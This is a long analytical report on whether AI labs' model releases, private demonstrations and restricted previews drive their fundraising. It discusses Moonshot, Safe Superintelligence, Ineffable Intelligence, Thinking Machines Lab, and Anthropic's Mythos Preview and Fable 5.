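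Other things were pushing the price up. Moonshot's annualized revenue grew from $200 million in April to $300 million in June, and investors were paying more for Chinese laboratories in general. *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026) put Zhipu's valuation at $80 billion at the time and reported that DeepSeek was seeking $59 billion. Some investors may also have expected K3 to be good, or tried it privately. In that case, the model itself, rather than its public release, affected the price before July 16.

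The terms of the funding round that was open during the launch give a better idea of how much the release added to Moonshot's valuation. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose title gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. Excluding the new money, the company was worth $31.5 billion, only 5% more than the $30 billion it had sought in June. Dina's *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (2026) also gives $31.5 billion, but Jiang's *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (2026) gives $30 billion, which would mean no increase.

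The amount raised changed more than the valuation. Moonshot had hoped to raise between $1 billion and $2 billion, and it raised at least $1.5 billion more than planned. A company may find it easier to accept more money mid-round than to renegotiate the valuation, so K3 could have greatly increased investor demand without changing the valuation much. But companies also like to set targets they expect to beat, so some of the extra money may reflect a low target.

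A lab that raises money soon after a launch has usually chosen the timing of both. It may delay a model until a funding round opens, or bring the round forward because a launch has gone well. *Zhipu share sale* (Dina, 2026) reports that Zhipu began to consider a large share sale in June, when its shares had risen by about 2,000% and Fable 5 was off the market. By July 9 it was seeking HK$31.4 billion, about $4 billion, according to *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (Cao, 2026). GLM-5.2 and the restrictions on Anthropic had both helped raise the share price, and Zhipu might have sold shares at that price whatever the reason for it.

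Funding also helps laboratories build better models. Moonshot began 2026 with more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in cash and raised more in the spring. A laboratory that investors already favour can afford more computing power, which makes it more likely to produce a strong model and to raise money again afterwards. Launches and funding would therefore go together even if investors ignored the launches. Press coverage makes the connection look stronger, because journalists are less likely to report a disappointing launch that leads to no funding than a successful one followed by a large round.

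To isolate the effect of a launch on fundraising, an investor would need to know how much the laboratory could have raised without it. The closest substitute would be to compare similar laboratories whose releases came earlier or later for an unrelated reason, such as a late chip delivery. No such study exists for Moonshot.

The best sign that K3 increased Moonshot's value is the company's next funding round. The $50 billion valuation was 43% above the one Moonshot had just agreed to, and a general boom is unlikely to explain the increase, since Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares had fallen sharply in mid-July. However, $50 billion was still only Moonshot's asking price when TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) described the round in early August, and investors had not yet shown that they would pay it.

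## Laboratories that raised billions before releasing a model

Moonshot had released several models before Kimi K3, so its investors always had something to test. Other laboratories have raised similar sums without releasing anything for outsiders to try. In May 2026 Deedy Das, a partner at the venture firm Menlo Ventures, counted more than 63 "neolabs", young laboratories that put research ahead of products. By his count, they had raised about $48 billion at combined valuations of more than $300 billion (虎嗅网, *没有产品、没有营收，这家AI公司如何做到51亿美元估值？*, 2026, a Chinese translation of a Forbes article).

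These laboratories raised billions without releasing a model, which makes them the strongest counterexamples to the claim that investors need a release. They may also show that private evidence works as well as a release, but that depends on what their investors relied on.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company promised to release nothing before its only planned product, a safe superintelligence. FutureSearch (2026), which publishes forecasts about AI companies, found that by November 14, 2026, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration. It estimated a 5% chance that SSI would release anything before the end of the year.

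| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Investors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | NFDG, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks (leading), Alphabet, Nvidia |
| July 2026 | $5 billion, according to one source | Not disclosed | Nvidia |

FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) gives the amounts and valuations for SSI's first two rounds. SSI (2025) named the investors in the first round on its website, and Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported that Alphabet and Nvidia had joined the second.

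SSI raised its first billion dollars within three months of its founding, when it probably had no model worth examining. Seven months later, investors valued the company 6.4 times as highly, although it had still published nothing. They may have seen good results in private, been reassured that Alphabet and Nvidia were investing, or been willing to pay more for any laboratory with a famous founder.

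In the summer of 2025, Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI, and Sutskever refused. A founder who knew that the research was failing would have had more reason to accept, so the refusal is some evidence that it was going well. But nobody has published the price, and Sutskever may care more about the project than about money. Gross, who also knew the research, left for Meta that same summer. His departure looks less encouraging, although Meta may simply have made an attractive offer.

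### What Nvidia saw

On July 27, 2026, Nvidia announced that it had invested in SSI "after obtaining rare access into the company’s closely guarded research" (Nvidia, 2026). The deal would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Neither company gave the amount, but a person briefed on the deal put it at $5 billion (Seetharaman, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*).

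Nvidia, which has the expertise to judge AI research, examined some of the laboratory's work in confidence and then invested billions. This appears to be the private route working as its defenders describe. But Nvidia did not disclose what its staff examined, whether they could run their own tests, or what they found. Two people told Seetharaman that the deal came together within weeks, which leaves little time for a long trial. However, Nvidia had owned shares since 2025 and may already have known something about the work.

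Some later accounts overstated Nvidia's endorsement. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) credited Nvidia with saying that SSI had reached significant research milestones, but the announcement contains no such statement. In it, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised Sutskever's earlier work, beginning with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current era of AI, and looked forward to "new breakthroughs". Sutskever himself called SSI's research "worthy of scaling up". Nvidia has therefore given no public judgment of the research it saw, other than by investing in SSI.

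A few weeks later, investors' remarks set off rumours of a launch. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides owns shares in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model in August. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just gained access to an unnamed model that would be the most important release of the year. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) concluded that the model was probably SSI's. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) described how the model might update its own weights while reading a document.

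No launch followed, and nobody has shown that Casado's model came from SSI. Shareholders benefit from this kind of excitement whether or not it is justified. Outsiders could check only the date in Baker's story, and it was wrong, though SSI may have changed its plans.

### Ineffable Intelligence's two prices

David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing system AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build AI that learns without human data. News outlets reported that it raised $1.1 billion in its first round, the largest first round ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. One investor told Forbes that Silver made his pitch in a half-hour video call, with no slides or written memo. The call left that investor's firm with many unanswered questions, and the firm was not persuaded.

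The valuation is a poor guide to how much investors believed in Ineffable, because the company sold shares at two very different prices. Company filings cited in the Forbes article show that Sequoia and other investors first paid $11 million at a pre-money valuation of about $55 million. About a month later, investors including Sequoia, Lightspeed, Index Ventures and DST Global put in $1.1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion. The $5.1 billion in the headlines is the sum of those last two figures.

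The average price can be worked out from these figures, if Ineffable issued no other shares in between:

1. The first $11 million bought 11/66 of the company, or 16.7%.
2. The next $1.1 billion bought 1.1/5.1, or 21.6%, and diluted the first investors' share to 13.1%.
3. Together, $1.111 billion bought 34.6%, which implies an average valuation of about $3.2 billion.

On the same assumption, the share price rose about 61-fold between the two sales. The article's figure of more than 70 comes from comparing the valuations before new money, which leaves out the shares created in the first sale.

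An investor who took part in both sales could have paid a much lower effective price still. Suppose one fund supplied the whole $11 million and then another $100 million at the higher price. It would own 15% of the company for $111 million, which implies a valuation of about $740 million, so it would make a profit overall even if Ineffable turned out to be worth only $1 billion. Most of the fund's money in this example goes in at the higher price, as did most of Sequoia's, according to a person familiar with the deal who spoke to Forbes.

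Brendan Foody, chief executive of the AI company Mercor, called the practice a "Sequoia scam", then added that other leading firms did it too. Shaun Maguire, a Sequoia partner, thought the name unfair and replied that this had happened only five times in seven years, and that other investors had chosen to pay several times more than Sequoia would. That is a reasonable defence of Sequoia, but it supports the main criticism that the higher price did not reflect the lead investor's own opinion.

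Funds that bought only at the higher price had no discount to protect them, so their decision is better evidence that they believed in the company, though they too may have hoped to sell to a more enthusiastic buyer. The headline figure also helps with recruiting, because candidates compare offers partly by the value of the shares. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) still gave the valuation as $5 billion in September, more than two months after Forbes had explained how the company arrived at it.

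### Thinking Machines Lab raised first and released later

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab at a $12 billion valuation before it had a model of its own. In March 2026, Nvidia invested in the company for a second time and agreed to supply chips needing at least a gigawatt of power (Bloomberg, *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips*, 2026). By then, outsiders could learn something about the laboratory's abilities from its published research and from Tinker, its service for customising other developers' models.

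Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) announced the company's first model on July 15. Inkling is an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, so anyone with enough hardware could test what investors had funded. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the laboratory itself said Inkling was not the best model available. By the company's own figures, it scored below the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI and below some Chinese ones.

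Inkling's design drew on DeepSeek-V3, and the later stages of its training used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 董 in *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*. Its scores therefore partly reflect other companies' research. Still, the team had trained a very large model from scratch, an ability that first-round investors had to take on trust.

The model should have disappointed any investor who expected one of the best in the world. Yet within two months Thinking Machines Lab was discussing a valuation of at least $40 billion before new investment, more than three times its earlier valuation, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. Investors may have been impressed that the laboratory could train a large model at all, or they may have cared more about its plan to let companies customise one.

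Nvidia's role as both supplier and investor makes Thinking Machines Lab's valuation harder to interpret. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was seeking $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) reported that in November the company was still preparing the round and a third of its team had left. Until the round closes, the $40 billion valuation is the company's target, and nobody knows what valuation investors would accept without Nvidia.

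### What took the place of a release

The founders' records best explain the earliest rounds, because investors had little else to judge. Past discoveries are hard to fake, and a founder cannot improve them to suit a funding round. Sutskever helped to create AlexNet as a graduate student, but AlphaGo and most of Sutskever's later work came from Google and OpenAI, where the two founders had plenty of colleagues and computers. Their records are therefore weaker evidence of what they can do in a new laboratory. They also don't explain why SSI's valuation rose from $5 billion to $32 billion between September 2024 and April 2025, when Sutskever's record barely changed.

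Besides whatever it learned from its access, Nvidia had a commercial reason to invest. SSI had previously relied mainly on Google's chips, according to 卜's *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*, so the deal won Nvidia a prominent customer from a rival. Globes expected the $5 billion to return to Nvidia as SSI bought its processors.

If Nvidia invested at the old $32 billion valuation, its $5 billion bought 13.5% of SSI. If SSI spends all of that money on Nvidia's products, and Nvidia keeps 60 cents of each dollar as in the earlier example, Nvidia gets $3 billion back. To break even, it then needs its SSI shares to be worth only $2 billion, which they would be if SSI were worth about $15 billion. Nvidia could therefore have invested at a valuation of $37 billion, including the new money, while thinking SSI was worth less than half that.

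This calculation assumes that Nvidia would not have sold those chips without SSI. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes to other customers, SSI's orders add nothing to its profit, and the investment is better evidence of what Nvidia thinks of the research. It is not publicly known which case is closer to the truth.

An investor's selectivity also matters. Nvidia has backed Anthropic, Thinking Machines and SSI, among others. Suppose it invests in 90% of strong laboratories and 70% of weak ones. Someone who gave a laboratory a 10% chance of being strong should raise that only to 12.5% on hearing that Nvidia had invested. If a venture fund backs 60% of strong laboratories and 10% of weak ones, its investment would raise the same estimate to 40%.

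Investors may also have bought SSI shares without thinking that the company would probably succeed. Suppose success would make it worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation Anthropic sought at its listing, and failure would leave it worth nothing. Suppose also that later funding rounds will halve an investor's share, and that the investor wants to double its money on average, which is about 15% a year for five years. Paying a $32 billion valuation then makes sense if the chance of success, *p*, satisfies

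*p* × 1,400 × ½ ≥ 2 × 32,

which means a chance of at least 9%. At Ineffable's $5.1 billion, 1.5% would be enough.

An investor can therefore put billions into a laboratory and still expect to lose the money. Private evidence could change such an investor's decision without proving much. If seeing SSI's research raised the investor's estimate of the chance of success from 5% to 10%, failure would still be nine times as likely as success. But the shares would be worth twice as much to the investor, which could turn a bad investment into a good one.

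Given the timing of the first rounds at SSI and Ineffable, investors were unlikely to be responding to a finished model. Outsiders know that a private review took place for Nvidia's 2026 investment in SSI, but not whether it changed Nvidia's decision. It would help to know the price Nvidia paid, whether the deal required SSI to buy Nvidia's chips, and, above all, whether an investor with nothing to sell to SSI saw the same research and paid the same price.

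### Evidence from ordinary start-ups

There are few neolabs to study, so research on start-ups in general is useful because its samples are much larger and most of the founders in them are not famous.

*Resources as Dual Sources of Advantage* (Hsu and Ziedonis, 2013) examines 370 venture-backed semiconductor start-ups and finds that investors valued a company about 28% more highly when its stock of patent applications doubled. Not all of this is signalling, because better companies may file more patents and a patent has some value as a legal right. But patents mattered more in early rounds and for founders without a successful record, as one would expect if investors use patents as evidence when they have little else to go on. This pattern also suggests why founders as well known as Sutskever and Silver could raise money with so little to show.

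A prototype is more like a released model than a patent is, because investors can see whether it works. In *Financial Signaling by Innovative Nascent Ventures*, Audretsch, Bönte and Mahagaonkar (2012) examined 906 American ventures that were just starting out and found that patents and prototypes were associated with a higher chance of obtaining outside equity. However, founders can show investors a prototype privately, so this finding supports the value of having a working product more than the value of releasing it.

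Public activity seems to attract investors to software companies. *Beefing IT Up for Your Investor?* (Conti, Peukert and Roche, 2021) linked data on 160,065 American start-ups to their accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Start-ups became more active there in the twelve months before their first funding round and less active in the twelve months after it. This suggests that they did some of the work to attract investors, but the timing alone does not prove it, because a company might also work hardest on its code just before it needs money and then turn to hiring and sales.

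*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) better separates cause from coincidence by using a cutoff in US Department of Energy research grants. The department ranks the small companies that apply and funds those above the cutoff. Companies just above and just below it should be similar, so a later difference between them is probably due to the grant. An early-stage grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later venture funding from about 10% to 19%.

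The grant money helped because it let companies build and test a prototype, which gave investors something better to judge. Howell concluded that investors probably did not treat the grant itself as a certificate of quality, partly because the officials' rankings did little to predict which companies would do well.

An AI laboratory uses computing power in much the same way. Nvidia's investment may help SSI build a strong model even if Nvidia learned nothing useful from its private access. If SSI releases an excellent model in 2028, that would not prove that Nvidia recognised its quality in 2026, because a tenfold increase in computing power could have produced that success by itself.

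The comparison has limits, since a $150,000 grant is much smaller than a $5 billion investment, and Howell's companies needed the money mainly to show that a technology worked. When Nvidia made its latest investment, SSI already had $3 billion, which was enough to build something investors could test, and SSI may have done so.

### Larger and later rounds

SSI raised $1 billion, then $2 billion, then $5 billion without releasing a model. Investors evidently do not necessarily need more public evidence as the number of rounds or the amount raised increases. Hsu and Ziedonis found that one kind of signal mattered less in later rounds. But later investors in an ordinary start-up can usually look at its products and sales, and SSI has neither.

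Venture investors provided SSI's first billion, Alphabet and Nvidia joined them in the second round, and Nvidia is the only investor named in the third. As the sums grew, SSI depended more on Nvidia, which could profit from SSI's spending. Other investors may have been unwilling to put in that much without more evidence, or SSI may have preferred Nvidia because it needed the chips.

A small chance of success is also harder to accept when a large sum goes into one laboratory. A fund that puts $2 billion into a single laboratory with a 9% chance of success has a 91% chance of losing everything. If it splits the money equally among twenty such laboratories, and their chances are independent, it has an 85% chance of backing at least one that succeeds. Investors who commit larger sums to one laboratory therefore need either a better chance of success or much more money overall.

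The totals are consistent with such a limit. The neolabs in Das's count had together raised less than half of the $119.5 billion that Anthropic raised in its listing and private placement. SSI's $8 billion is less than 1% of the computing commitments in Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic is older and has large revenues, so the comparison does not isolate the value of a release. But revenues on that scale require a product, and a laboratory that never sells one has to raise the same money from investors willing to wait for a return.

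Globes reported in August that some of SSI's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. It listed Nvidia, Alphabet, Sequoia and several others as backers but did not specify which investors these were. FutureSearch nevertheless gave a 42% chance that SSI would release nothing before the end of 2028.

SSI's share price could show whether investors were losing confidence, but its last reported valuation, $32 billion, dates from April 2025. FutureSearch thought there was about an even chance that this would still be the latest public figure at the end of 2027, since SSI had already accepted an investment from Nvidia without disclosing the price. Nvidia may have paid more or less than the 2025 investors did.

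## What demonstrations and limited access can prove

Nvidia examined Safe Superintelligence's research before investing, but neither company has said who chose what Nvidia looked at. How much an investor can learn from a private look at a model depends on who makes that choice. A laboratory that picks the tasks and shows only the results can make a mediocre model look excellent, but it is much harder to fool an investor who spends a month using the model for its own work.

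### Who controls the test

Suppose a model can do 30% of the tasks that interest an investor. If the laboratory tries 40 of these tasks in private, it has about an 80% chance of getting at least ten successes, enough for a demonstration video that shows ten tasks and no failures. It can try more tasks if it falls short. If the investor instead picks ten tasks independently and at random from its own work, the chance that the model does all ten is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million.

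| Test | Who picks the tasks | What the laboratory still controls | Chance that this model looks flawless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded demonstration | Laboratory | Which attempts to show, and the editing | 80% |
| Live demonstration | Laboratory | Which tasks to rehearse | 28% |
| One session with the visitor's tasks | Visitor | The time allowed | 0.0006% |
| Weeks of use on the visitor's own work | Visitor | Who gets access | Practically zero |

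Suppose an investor thinks a laboratory is equally likely to have a mediocre model or a far better one. After seeing the laboratory's demonstration film, the investor should raise the probability of the better model only from 50% to about 55%, because the mediocre model could probably have produced enough material for the film too.

A live demonstration rules out editing but not rehearsal. If the model always succeeds at the same 30% of tasks, the laboratory can choose those tasks, and a live demonstration is as easy to stage as a recorded one. Rehearsal doesn't help if the model has a 30% chance on every attempt at every task, so the live demonstration is then as demanding as the investor's own test. Real models fall between these extremes. The table assumes that the laboratory first has to find ten successes in private, and that the model then has a 90% chance of repeating each one.

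A visitor who picks the tasks should not insist on a perfect score. A model that succeeds 95% of the time will still fail at least one of ten tasks about 40% of the time. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, that model will pass 99% of the time, while a model that succeeds 30% of the time will pass about once in 600 tests.

Ten tasks are too few to show much about a model's reliability. A model that is right 74% of the time has a one in twenty chance of getting all ten right. To have the same chance of a perfect score on 300 tasks, it would have to be right 99% of the time. Weeks of ordinary work can supply 300 tasks, and these are the tasks the visitor would pay for, but the visitor needs staff who can check the answers.

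Even the best private test can mislead people who only hear about it. If 50 companies try a model and the laboratory quotes the five most enthusiastic, readers see only what the laboratory selected, much as they would in a demonstration film. Results that testers publish themselves are better evidence, especially if they include failures.

### Ernie Bot and the Gemini video

Baidu, the Chinese search company, introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot on March 16, 2023, with a recorded demonstration, though many people had expected a live one. Its shares fell 10% before closing down 6.4%, according to The Standard's *Baidu unveils ChatGPT rival Ernie Bot*. Taylor (2023), in *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut*, put the loss at $3 billion.

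Baidu's shares recovered the next day. Esme Pau, an analyst at Macquarie, told CNN that the recorded demonstration had made investors doubt how robust the bot was (*Baidu stock rebounds after falling sharply in wake of ChatGPT-style bot demo*). Some users, including analysts, had since tried the bot and found it more capable than the presentation suggested.

Investors had reasoned like the buyers in Milgrom's model, who treat missing evidence as bad news. Because Baidu hadn't let Ernie Bot perform live, they inferred that it couldn't. This was sensible but too pessimistic, since Baidu may just have been cautious. Later that month, Baidu replaced a public livestream with a closed-door meeting, and its shares fell by as much as 4.5%, as reported in Reuters' *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie*. Reuters tested the bot itself and found that it had a good command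 of Chinese but made factual errors.

This example covers only a few days of one company's share price, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 two days before the launch, which made any rival look worse. But the price fell on evidence that Baidu controlled and rose when outsiders chose the questions, which fits the ranking.

Google's Gemini video of December 2023 appeared to show the model chatting with a person about things it could see and hear. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, shared it as the best way to understand what Gemini could do. A note under the video disclosed that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Google then confirmed the model had not been responding to voice or video.

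Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice-president, nevertheless called the video "completely real", as Robison (2023) reported in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*. The defence is reasonable if it means that Gemini wrote the answers. But viewers needed to know what Google had given the model to judge how well it handled speech and moving images. Google explained the method in a public blog post on the same day, but the video had 1.6 million views, and most viewers probably didn't see the post.

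### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 reached the top of the ranking because companies used the model on their own software for weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had been using the model since February 24 and that some partners had it several weeks before the announcement on April 7. It argues that Anthropic's own safety policy required the company to publish a risk analysis when those partners first got access. During those weeks, a few large companies could test a model that everyone else knew about only from a leak. Securities law restricts this kind of unequal access when the companies are also investors.

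Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also had access, for a total of about 50, although in some early coverage the total was reported as 40. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of the model's hacking skill. As evidence of that skill, it reported thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old. Anthropic described a few flaws that the software's owners had already repaired, so outsiders could check those, but they had to wait to check many others.

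Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own systems. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and judged the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 91% of those they checked (1,587) were real, but only 62% (1,094) were as serious as the model had estimated.

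Anthropic projected that the scan would eventually yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The projection assumes that the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones, and it would be too high if reviewers had started with the most promising. The April claim of "thousands" came before reviewers had confirmed that many, but it was probably true.

### Results from testers outside Anthropic

Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview and could compare it with its predecessor on the same browser. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, an earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox, and Mythos Preview found 271. The comparison was not controlled, because Mozilla's engineers had learned from the first scan, which would help the newer model, and had already fixed the flaws that were easiest to find, which would hurt it. Still, practice alone cannot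 explain a twelvefold increase. Mozilla added that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the flaws, which agrees with Anthropic's claim that models could now surpass all but the most skilled people.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that, in its own tests, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute warned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. Because there were only ten attempts, the results are also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

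The best-known sceptical result came from curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview and signed a contract but never received access. Someone else ran the scan and sent a report, which listed five "confirmed" security flaws (Stenberg, 2026). Curl's security team concluded that one was a real flaw of low severity, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier tools and called the hype "primarily marketing".

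Defenders of the model reply that curl was an unusually hard target. Other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes there in less than a year. This partly explains the result, but by about the end of May curl's team had twelve confirmed flaws waiting for its next release, so there was more to find than one scan had turned up. However, the twelve came from a large number of reports by many researchers, so they do not show that any other single tool would have done better.

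A second objection concerned the examples Anthropic had chosen to publicise. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort (2026) gave eight cheap or open-weight models the relevant code for two of these examples. All eight found the first flaw, but only one fully explained the second. Success at tasks that cheap models can also do is poor evidence of a special model. But recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system, and most of these models also reported a flaw in repaired code. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a competing service.

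*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* (2026), an essay by a security tester, describes a closer comparison. The security company Semgrep pointed other models at the files containing the same two flaws, without saying what was wrong, and none of them found either flaw. The essay concludes that Mythos Preview was much better than its rivals at discovering and exploiting unknown flaws but not at other security work. In ExploitBench, which tests exploitation, Mythos Preview took full control in 16 to 18 of 41 cases, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in one or two. Anthropic supported ExploitBench's development, so the ExploitBench result is not entirely independent evidence.

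GPT-5.5 reached a similar level to Mythos Preview in the AI Security Institute's tests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Willison (2026) pointed out on April 30 that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available. Anthropic's lead over public models on these tests had lasted about three weeks. In February, the AI Security Institute had estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. A model that an investor tests privately in April may no longer be exceptional by the time a deal closes in the autumn.

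### The public release of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, would get access. It said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as the company knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to release these abilities to everyone. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

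The two announcements are less contradictory than they look. Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, as Axios explained in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, but filters screened requests to Fable 5 and sent any that concerned hacking or dangerous biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had released the model but withheld the ability that worried it. Still, its head of product management, Dianne Penn, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), and a week is a short time to gain that confidence.

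Public tests mostly confirmed what partners could have concluded in private. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5 first on its index with a score of 64.9, about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5. ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by one point on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic had reported better scores than its competitors on every benchmark, but GPT-5.5 did better on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, passing 24.0% compared with 22.0% for Fable 5.

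The filters caused some of that shortfall, and they made the model hard to measure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026) collected the testers' complaints:

- Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of its tasks, so the winning score belongs partly to a different model.
- Vals AI counted refusals as failures in one version of its results. On a set of graduate-level science questions, this moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.
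- ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private test because Anthropic would have kept the questions for 30 days.

Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about security and biology. A public release is a stronger test than limited access only for the abilities that the laboratory releases. Anyone could check Fable 5's programming and general reasoning, but investors still had to rely on Mozilla, the AI Security Institute and other selected testers to assess the ability that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

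### Fundraising during the same months

| 2026 | Model | Company |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Valuation of about $380 billion, revenue of $30 billion a year |
| June 1–2 | About 150 more organisations to get access | Plans for a stock market listing become public |
| June 9 | Fable 5 released | |
| November | | Listing and private placement raise $119.5 billion |

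The April figures come from *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026). The wider access came one day after Anthropic disclosed its plans to go public (9to5Mac, 2026).

The dates in the table are weak evidence of a sales campaign, because a company that spends most of a year preparing to sell shares will make any announcement near some step in the process. Mythos also cannot account for all of the enthusiasm, since the $30 billion figure implied a 58% rise in March alone, before Anthropic had announced the model.

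Private access has a more direct connection to investment. Four of the seven technology companies named as cornerstone investors in November had been launch partners in Project Glasswing. Engineers at the four companies (Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had been able to test the model on their own systems for months. But by November anyone could use Fable 5, and all four companies do business with Anthropic, so they might well have bought the shares without a preview.

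### What withholding a model can signal

Withholding a model is poor evidence that the model is good. A laboratory with an excellent model gives up revenue by keeping it private, while a laboratory with nothing to sell loses nothing by announcing that its model is too dangerous to release. Spence's condition is the reverse, that a credible signal must cost the stronger sender less than the weaker one. Investors had reason to believe Mythos Preview was capable because Mozilla and others tested it, and Anthropic's refusal to sell it added very little evidence.

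Withholding a model can be evidence of a company's intentions if doing so is expensive. Suppose a release would add $2 billion to a company's profit, while the publicity from withholding the model is worth $0.5 billion. A careful company that values the avoided harm at another $2 billion will withhold the model, while a company that ignores the harm will release it, so outsiders can tell them apart.

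Now suppose all of the company's chips are already in use. To serve the new model, it would have to take chips away from an older one that earns nearly as much, so a release would add only $0.2 billion. The careless company would then also withhold the model for the publicity, and its decision would look exactly like the careful company's.

Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, shared the concern about misuse but told Nolan in April that Anthropic probably lacked the chips to serve Mythos to everyone. Later events give this suspicion some support. Artificial Analysis reported that Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until June 22 and planned to restore it "once capacity allows". The free use that Anthropic gave its partners probably cost the company well under $100 million. Mythos Preview's list price was two and a half times Fable 5's,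 so $100 million of use at that price would have cost $40 million at Fable 5's.

Anthropic's safety concern may have been real even if it was short of chips. Its stated reason was that defenders needed time, and the May figures support this. It had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. If attackers had got the same tool in April, they could have searched for flaws faster than volunteers could fix them. The release of GPT-5.5 the same month weakens this argument. Either OpenAI accepted a risk that Anthropic would not, or the extra danger from Mythos lay mainly in discovering unknown flaws, which the institute's tests did not measure.

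Critics who call the episode marketing claim that Anthropic benefited and that it exaggerated. The benefit is hard to dispute. Paulo Shakarian, a professor at Syracuse University, told Nolan that Project Glasswing was responsible and also good for the brand, because it appealed to the security chiefs who influence what large companies buy. Anthropic did exaggerate some details, such as the severity ratings, but not its central claim. A company that was bluffing would be unlikely to have given the model to a government institute and dozens of expert security teams that could expose it. Bruce Schneier, a security expert and prominent critic, relied on AISLE's research and apparently advises AISLE, so he may have an interest of his own.

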